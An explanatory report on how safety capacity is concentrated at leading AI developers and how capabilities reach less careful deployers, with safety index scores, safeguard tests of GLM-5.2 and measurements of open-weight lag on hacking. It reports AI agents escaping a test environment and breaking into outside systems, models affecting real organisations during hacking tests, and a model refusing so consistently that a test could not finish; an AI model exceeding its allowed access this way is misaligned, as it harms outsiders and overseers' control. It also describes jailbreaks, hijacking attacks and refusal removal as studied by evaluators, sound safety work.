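# Safety expertise at the leading AI developers and the risk from less careful deployers

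## Who builds, adapts and deploys AI models, and the argument in outline

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can carry out many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing software. The few companies whose models are the most capable at a given time are called **capability leaders**, or frontier developers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies employ people to find out how a model might cause harm and to prevent it, but many of those who put models to use have nobody in that role.

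The harm can come from deliberate misuse or from a model's failure. Someone may use a model to break into computers or get help with a biological weapon. A model may also fail during legitimate work, for instance by inventing facts or taking a wrong action before a person can step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists both among the main risks.

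**Safety capacity** means the people, knowledge, tools, computing power and authority that an organisation can use to find and reduce the dangers of an AI system. A **laggard deployer** is anyone who puts a capable model to use with much less ability or will to make it safe than the leaders have. A company that trails in capability can still be careful, so it isn't necessarily a laggard in this sense. Whether the gap between leaders and laggards is dangerous depends partly on how models get from the leaders to the laggards, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates most of that route.

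### Training and release

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. Developers of such models begin by collecting and cleaning data. They then start pre-training, the first stage of training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number. Training adjusts these numbers when the output is wrong. The finished numbers are the model's **weights**. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

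A second stage, post-training, turns the raw model into something people can use, largely by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Moonshot said on its Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is its earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training in hundreds of subject areas.

Safety training usually takes place at this stage too. The developer rewards the model for refusing requests for, say, malicious software, until this behaviour is part of the weights. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. Moonshot did this for hacking by removing data about cyberattacks and cybersecurity while keeping general programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for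 a similar version without these measures. The filtering left most of the ability in place, and the new model still did better than its predecessor. Trained refusals and missing knowledge are both **model-level safeguards**, meaning that they are part of the weights.

Up to this point the developer alone can see, change or stop what happens, unless it chooses to invite outsiders in.

Moonshot first released the model as a hosted service. Customers used it through Moonshot's apps or through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can scan requests, close accounts, put a filter in front of the model and replace the model overnight. These protections are called **system-level safeguards** because they lie outside the weights. OpenAI used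 this kind of control in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Even here, the developer has limited control. It sees the requests but little of the office or hospital where the answers are used. Some hosted services also let customers train the model further, which can override its safeguards even though the weights never leave the developer's computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes both limits.

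By 5 November Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for downloading models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That made Kimi K3.1 Pro an **open-weight model**, one whose weights anyone can download. A company can have good commercial reasons for publishing weights. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers after three days. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines. Users also benefit, because a hospital can keep patient records on its premises and researchers can examine the model directly.

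Moonshot still controls its own hosted service, but it cannot monitor how people use the downloaded copies or recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the download, but every existing copy would still work. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

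Some developers add intermediate steps between offering a model as a hosted service and releasing its weights for download. Z.AI, another Chinese company, first let selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, and finally published the weights.

### Adaptation and daily use

Running a model with trillions of weights requires expensive machines, so many people will use even the open version through a company that hosts it. That company can monitor and block those users, which Moonshot cannot do.

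Others take the weights to change them. **Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on new data, and is usually short and inexpensive. Harvey, a San Francisco firm that sells AI for legal work, fine-tuned Kimi K3 to make its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*). Someone who changes another developer's model in this way is a **downstream modifier**. The modifier picks the new data, decides how much to test the result and can abandon the project. The original developer has no technical means of doing any of this and may not know the project exists. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, whether or not the modifier intends it. **Tamper resistance** is how much effort someone with the weights needs to undo a model-level safeguard.

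A developer can also transfer some of one model's abilities to another without a copy of the first model's weights, by training the second model on the first model's outputs. This is called **distillation**. Researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Keeping the weights private does not prevent distillation, because users of a hosted model still receive its outputs.

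A model such as GPT-5 is different from a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A **deployer** is anyone who puts a model or a product built on it to use, whether or not they changed it (the law has its own definitions). Harvey is both a deployer and a modifier. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) gives better-known examples. The deployer decides which records the model can read, which actions it can take without a person's approval, and whether anyone keeps a log. The deployer can also switch off many protections that came with the model. A **default safeguard** is a protection that is active unless the deployer switches it off.

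The user, at the end of the chain, sees the least. A lawyer who asks an AI product to check a contract gets an answer and can doubt it, complain or stop using the product. The firm that runs the product can see from its logs that a mistake keeps recurring, and can change the settings or withdraw the product. The developer of the original open-weight model hears of the mistake only if somebody reports it.

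### Four kinds of laggard

Moonshot is an example of *a developer some months behind the frontier*. Its K3.1 Pro entered fourth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator. The **diffusion lag** is the time between a capability first appearing in a leader's model and its becoming available to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts this lag at only several months for open-weight models. Such a developer counts as a laggard here only if its safety work is also much weaker than the leaders'. Moonshot's removal of hacking data shows that such a company may take some care. Others take less. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment by their own institute, the Centre for Future Generations, in which some developers had robust safety protocols and others had no structured framework.

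A firm like Harvey modifies a model to get better legal answers and doesn't intend to weaken its safeguards. But Özcan and colleagues point out that small, seemingly harmless changes can damage a model's safety training, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Such a firm is a laggard if it checks only that the new model is good at law, because it may then unknowingly sell a product with weaker safeguards than the original.

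A small deployer might be a clinic that buys an assistant to sort patients' messages by urgency. The clinic doesn't modify the model, and none of its doctors or its receptionist knows how to check whether the assistant regularly underrates the urgency of messages from one group of patients. A software shop with five employees is in a similar position when it gives a programming assistant access to a customer's live database. These deployers may use the best hosted model on the market, with every safeguard working, and still give it a task or access that it shouldn't have.

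Some people already use open-weight models to do harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues sort those who might exploit an open-weight model by skill and resources, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to actors with computing power comparable to a developer's. Ordinary users don't need the skills of the others, because one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for anyone with a suitable machine to run.

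The clinic and the well-meaning modifier lack ability, and would use a better test or a safer setting if someone gave them one. The abuser lacks will, and would switch off the safer setting at once. A third group is companies that could test their products properly and know they should, but would rather ship a month earlier. They mean no harm, and a legal duty or an angry customer might change their conduct, but more knowledge will not. A developer behind the frontier can fall into any of these groups, and the right remedy depends on which one. Advice and tools help those who lack ability. The only technical protections that work against people who intend harm are those they cannot easily remove and those that shield their targets.

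### The argument in five premises

Five claims underlie the argument that this mismatch is dangerous and that more safety work at the leading companies will not by itself fix it.

1. **The leaders hold most safety capacity.** This fails if universities, public institutes, security firms and the deployers themselves have a large share of it between them.
2. **Capabilities reach others within months.** For this to be false, the diffusion lag would have to stretch to years, at least for the dangerous capabilities.
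3. **Safeguards do not travel with capabilities.** Tse and colleagues write of open-weight models that developer-side controls "do not travel with the weights"; the premise fails if protections inside the weights survive fine-tuning and distillation, or if those who adapt models reliably put equivalent protections back.
4. **The harm that laggards can do is a large part of the total risk.** This is wrong if nearly all serious harm requires the newest models, which only the leaders have, or if society's defences improve before older capabilities spread.
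5. **Safety practices spread more slowly than capabilities.** This fails if tests, tools and working routines reach new deployers as quickly as the models do.

The conclusion is that more safety work at the leading developers leaves much of the risk in place, unless that work reaches less careful deployers without effort on their part or protects others from them.

The leaders' own models could do great harm, and the argument is compatible with spending heavily to prevent it. "Much of the risk" is a claim about proportions, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, without which the other four describe careless use of AI but no great danger.

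The two exceptions in the conclusion leave the leaders plenty to do. The first is work that reaches laggards without effort on their part, such as a filter that is already running when the clinic opens its account, or weights that never contained hazardous knowledge. The second is protecting others from laggards. If a leader's model learns to find a new class of software flaw, and others will have the same ability some months later, the leader can help the software's owners fix those flaws in the meantime. An **adaptation buffer** is this use of the diffusion lag to prepare society before a dangerous capability is widespread. It can work even against people who want to do harm, because it does not depend on their cooperation, but it lasts only as long as the lag does.

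## What safety capacity is and who has it

The argument's first premise is that the leading developers hold most safety capacity. Safety capacity consists of specialist staff, computing power for safety research, published research, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of use, security, and the authority to delay a release. These parts can be counted or at least compared, but public information about them is uneven and mostly concerns companies that develop models. A clinic that only deploys a model has no reason to publish such information.

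### Staff, computing power and research

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked nine developers roughly how many researchers and engineers work mainly on technical safety. Z.ai reported more than ten, in a team that handles immediate product safety, such as filters. OpenAI and Anthropic each described several teams, whose work ranges from testing for dangerous capabilities to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Neither gave a headcount. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly cover more safety subjects than Z.ai and probably have more safety staff, but the survey doesn't show how many more.

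Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such breakdowns as a way for the public to follow what goes on inside AI developers.

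Six per cent for safety is still a very large sum. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that may have gone on serving customers, and the 6 per cent applies only to research and development. But even if research and development took just a tenth of the spending, the safety share would be about $60 million a quarter. By comparison, a fund for outside safety researchers run by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year.

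The figure covers one week at one company, which decided what to count as safety work. Safety work is hard to classify because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may both prevent accidents and make the product more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for sorting such work but concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort it perfectly. They also expect companies to relabel their activities if a limit depends on the label.

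OpenAI has disclosed that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure covers only the monitoring of models at work, so it is little help in judging whether OpenAI spends more or less on safety research than Anthropic.

Published research is easier to count. The Future of Life Institute extended a list, begun by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, of company publications that could help prevent large-scale harm from AI. From 2023 to May 2026, the nine companies published 127 of them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114, or nine in ten. Their share was similar in 2025 (38 of 41) and in the first five months of 2026 (20 of 24). Four companies had none: xAI, the American developer of Grok; Mistral, from France; and the Chinese companies DeepSeek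 and Z.ai. A count of papers doesn't measure their quality and misses work that a company doesn't publish. For example, the institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research that went directly into its products. The list also excludes universities, so it shows only how published research is distributed among these companies.

### Tests, monitoring, security and authority

Before a release, the leading developers test whether a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. They often use a version without trained refusals, because refusals can hide what the model knows. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, which includes these tests. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on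 its flagship model. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so it comes closer to measuring the danger than quizzing the model does.

The leading developers' scale is most visible in monitoring, where they can run searches that no small deployer could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests, after a set-up error left them connected to the internet. Staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, they noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million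 that this first pass flagged, and the search found no other incident as serious.

Some companies behind the leading developers also monitor their own use of models. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity. The institute found no public plan for monitoring internal use at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute points out that monitoring of customers does not cover downloaded copies of a model.

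Security is the part of safety capacity with the least public information. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights from theft, and the Future of Life Institute could not assess it. The leading developers have had visible security failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

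Staff who find a problem also need someone who can act on it. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and Meta's safety framework does not give its board that power. At Anthropic, an independent trust can gradually appoint a majority of the directors, so it has influence over the company but no direct say over a release. All four companies have weakened earlier pledges to pause.

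Companies sometimes pause training or delay releases, with or without formal rules. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. The same month Z.ai, which has no published safety framework, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

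The index combines most of these parts into one score per company. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey. Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The domains contain 37 indicators in total, and each expert decided how much weight to give each one. The overall score is the average of the domain scores, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The earlier scores come from the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

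| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 40 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | 4 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | 0 |

The top three barely moved. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, having published a more detailed safety framework and answered the survey it had skipped in the winter. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. Small changes in score mean little, because the winter panel had eight members, some of them different from the summer's, and the summer edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

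These scores largely measure disclosure and process. The institute's staff can't verify what companies tell them, and they acknowledge that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. For example, xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D and its governance grade from D to F. That edition was the first since the original for which xAI returned no survey. The drop may partly reflect silence about its safety work and partly a real decline, and the score doesn't separate the two.

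The domain on current harms comes closest to measuring results. It draws on standard safety tests and publicly reported incidents, such as lawsuits over suicides that allegedly followed long conversations with chatbots. The institute thinks this evidence probably understates the harm. None of the 37 indicators counts a company's users, so a company graded C with hundreds of millions of users could easily do more damage than a company graded F with few users.

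### How the safeguards of GLM-5.2 compared

Testing a model directly does not depend on what its developer discloses. Two organisations tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, after Z.ai released it with open weights on 16 June. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. To examine its safeguards, CAISI's staff ran the downloaded weights on their own servers, but they accessed the US models through the developers' APIs with the public filters on. They therefore compared only the model-level safeguards of Z.ai with both the model-level and system-level safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. This fairly represents what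 someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but Z.ai's hosted service may refuse more requests.

CAISI first gave the models 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the purpose was not stated, refusing none of the ten tasks that CAISI gave it from ExploitBench. The test is built around real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. In each task, which could run to 300 turns, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

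GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so the answers may have been wrong.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI set up a simulated office with emails, calendars and files, and selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US models.

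SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, also compared GLM-5.2 with US models. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

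SaferAI's result seems to contradict the refusals that CAISI recorded. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks were less like openly malicious questions than like the ExploitBench tasks, which look like ordinary technical work. If so, both assessments found the same gap. Z.ai can evidently train a model to refuse crude requests and resist hijacking, and a small company that uses GLM-5.2 to sort its email benefits from this without any effort, but the US services did more to stop people whose requests don't reveal what they intend.

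Refusing such requests also hinders people who defend software, because they need to build attacks too. Z.ai may have had the skill to make its model refuse but chosen to make it helpful instead. Whether it lacked the skill hardly matters for someone who has the weights and intends harm, since CAISI notes that known methods can remove refusals altogether.

### Capable companies with little safety capacity

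xAI is the clearest counterexample to the premise's assumption that the companies with the most capable models also lead in safety. The Future of Life Institute selected companies for its safety index mainly by their place on a leaderboard of the most capable models in April 2026. xAI qualified but scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The index reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, or any procedure connecting a worrying test result to a release decision. Unlike Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, xAI does have a published safety framework.

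A high place in the index also doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and also in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

So the premise should name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rather than capability leaders in general. This distinction also affects the choice of remedy. According to CAISI, Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million. That is about a hundredth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Free tools and published methods could help a company with so little revenue, although Z.ai's stock-market value of $65 billion in July suggests that it could afford a larger safety team. xAI competes with the world's best-funded developers, so lack of money or information is probably not its main obstacle. Customers or regulators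 would have to make it more expensive for xAI to neglect safety.

### Whether the leaders have enough

Developers can hold most of the safety capacity and still have too little. Anthropic has the highest score in the index, and METR's reviews of its safety case are the best evidence on this point.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It gives three reasons. First, the models probably don't have strong abilities that they could use covertly. Second, given how Anthropic trained and examined the models, they are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Third, safeguards such as monitoring, code reviews and isolated test environments would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

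In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

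The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Their judgement still matters because protection that comes from limited capability disappears as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

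This weakens the idea that the rest of the industry would be safe if it copied the leaders. So does the index, in which no company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. Neither finding refutes the premise, which is about the leaders' share of safety capacity, not whether they have enough.

If the risk from misalignment is low because models have limited capability, as METR reasons, then it is also low for any company running an equally weak or weaker model, careful or not. For now, the leaders' greater safety capacity therefore probably makes more difference to misuse, where a person supplies the harmful intention and the model only has to help.

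### Governments, universities and independent testers

Much safety capacity lies outside the companies. Government institutes can test any open-weight model without asking its developer. In July 2026 the US and British institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

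Governments can also order a model's suspension, which no tester has the authority to do. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

Their testing can also go wrong. The British institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

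Universities supply many of the tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and CAISI took other material from New York University and Arizona State University. Anyone can use such tests, so knowledge of how to test a model is much less concentrated than one would infer from counting company publications.

Academic researchers have less computing power and less access to the leading closed models. Anthropic usually grants outside safety researchers $1,000 of free use, and OpenAI's comparable programme offers up to the same amount. Both reserve deeper access for selected testers. Several companies that score badly in the index give researchers more access by publishing their models' weights. DeepSeek also releases intermediate versions from its training.

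Independent testers such as METR have gained deeper access to the leading companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with their participation. The companies still decide how much the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

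Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore hold most of the safety capacity that depends on large computing budgets or on control of closed models. Skill in designing tests and judging results is spread more widely. Neither reaches small deployers automatically. A clinic could learn from CAISI's assessment that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but someone would have to test the clinic's own assistant there, with its own instructions and patient records, to find out whether it underrates urgent messages.

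## How far behind the laggards are, and what harm comes from them

The second premise of the argument is that capabilities reach others within months. Testing it requires measuring the diffusion lag, which can be defined in several ways. The lag can start when a model first works inside the leading company or when customers can first use it. It can end when a competitor's hosted service matches that model, when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable one, or when a comparable one runs on a gaming computer. Most measurements run from the leader's public release to the publication of comparable weights, because outsiders know both dates.

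### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what falling costs mean for large and small developers.

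The model has two steps. An investment *i* buys *b* = *f*(*i*) computing operations, where *f* depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce performance *p* = *g*(*b*), where *g* depends on how good the training methods are. Performance is therefore *p* = *g*(*f*(*i*)). Chips and methods both improve, so the same money yields more performance each year.

This has two consequences. The **access effect** is that a given ability costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The **performance effect** is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more ability. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new ability first, and the rest reach it later.

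How far a small developer lags behind the leader depends on how unequal their budgets are and how fast costs fall. Suppose the cost of reaching a given ability falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, and a small developer spends a sixteenth of what the leader spends. The small developer reaches that ability two years after the leader, when training costs a sixteenth as much. In general, if the leader spends *R* times as much and costs fall by a factor of *c* each year, the lag is log *R* / log *c* years. The lag is shorter when costs fall faster, though the leader stays ahead. It grows if the leader raises its spending faster than everyone else, as Pilz and colleagues say the largest investors have done.

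Staying ahead helps a leader win customers, but it doesn't take older abilities away from anyone. An attack that breaks into a hospital's outdated software works whether or not somebody else has a better attack. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest investors and then spread. They also distinguish performance, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, from practical capabilities, such as writing software. Capabilities can emerge abruptly even though performance rises smoothly, so it is hard to foresee when a dangerous one will first appear.

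Most laggards never pay for training. Once one developer has reached an ability and published the weights, everyone who can run the model has that ability too. Laggards can also avoid the cost of training through distillation or theft. People who want to use their own equipment wait longer, because large models need expensive machines. Even so, an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the leading models from a year or less before.

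### Current measurements

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the same hacking exercises as a series of older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

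One part of the test had 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5 months older.

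The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which came out almost 7 months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. No defenders were watching the networks, so a real attack would be harder.

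The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. A criminal who tries the same method on thousands of targets may gain more from a model that costs a fortieth as much than from one that is five months newer.

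Epoch AI combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, while the best closed models had reached 171. GLM-5.3's score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which is the basis for the lag of 6 to 7 months that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

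The lag is shortest on a measure of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

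Two other organisations have measured models' general ability with their own collections of tests. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. The same month, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had been 4 months behind on average.

| Source | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
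| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

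### Why the figures differ

Some of the difference comes from measuring the lag to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days without any change in the model, because the lag of the best open-weight model increases by a day every day until a better one appears. Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure also measures the lag to the date of the analysis, in mid-October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. The lag at release was therefore at most 5 to 6 months, well within AISI's range, which is based on release dates.

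The size of the gap depends at least as much on the task, and a single figure for cybersecurity doesn't show the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. But GLM-5.3 was far behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

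A model that is strong in general may be weak at hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. Other models lag less at hacking than they do overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was about 8 months behind overall by CAISI's measure but 5 months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks.

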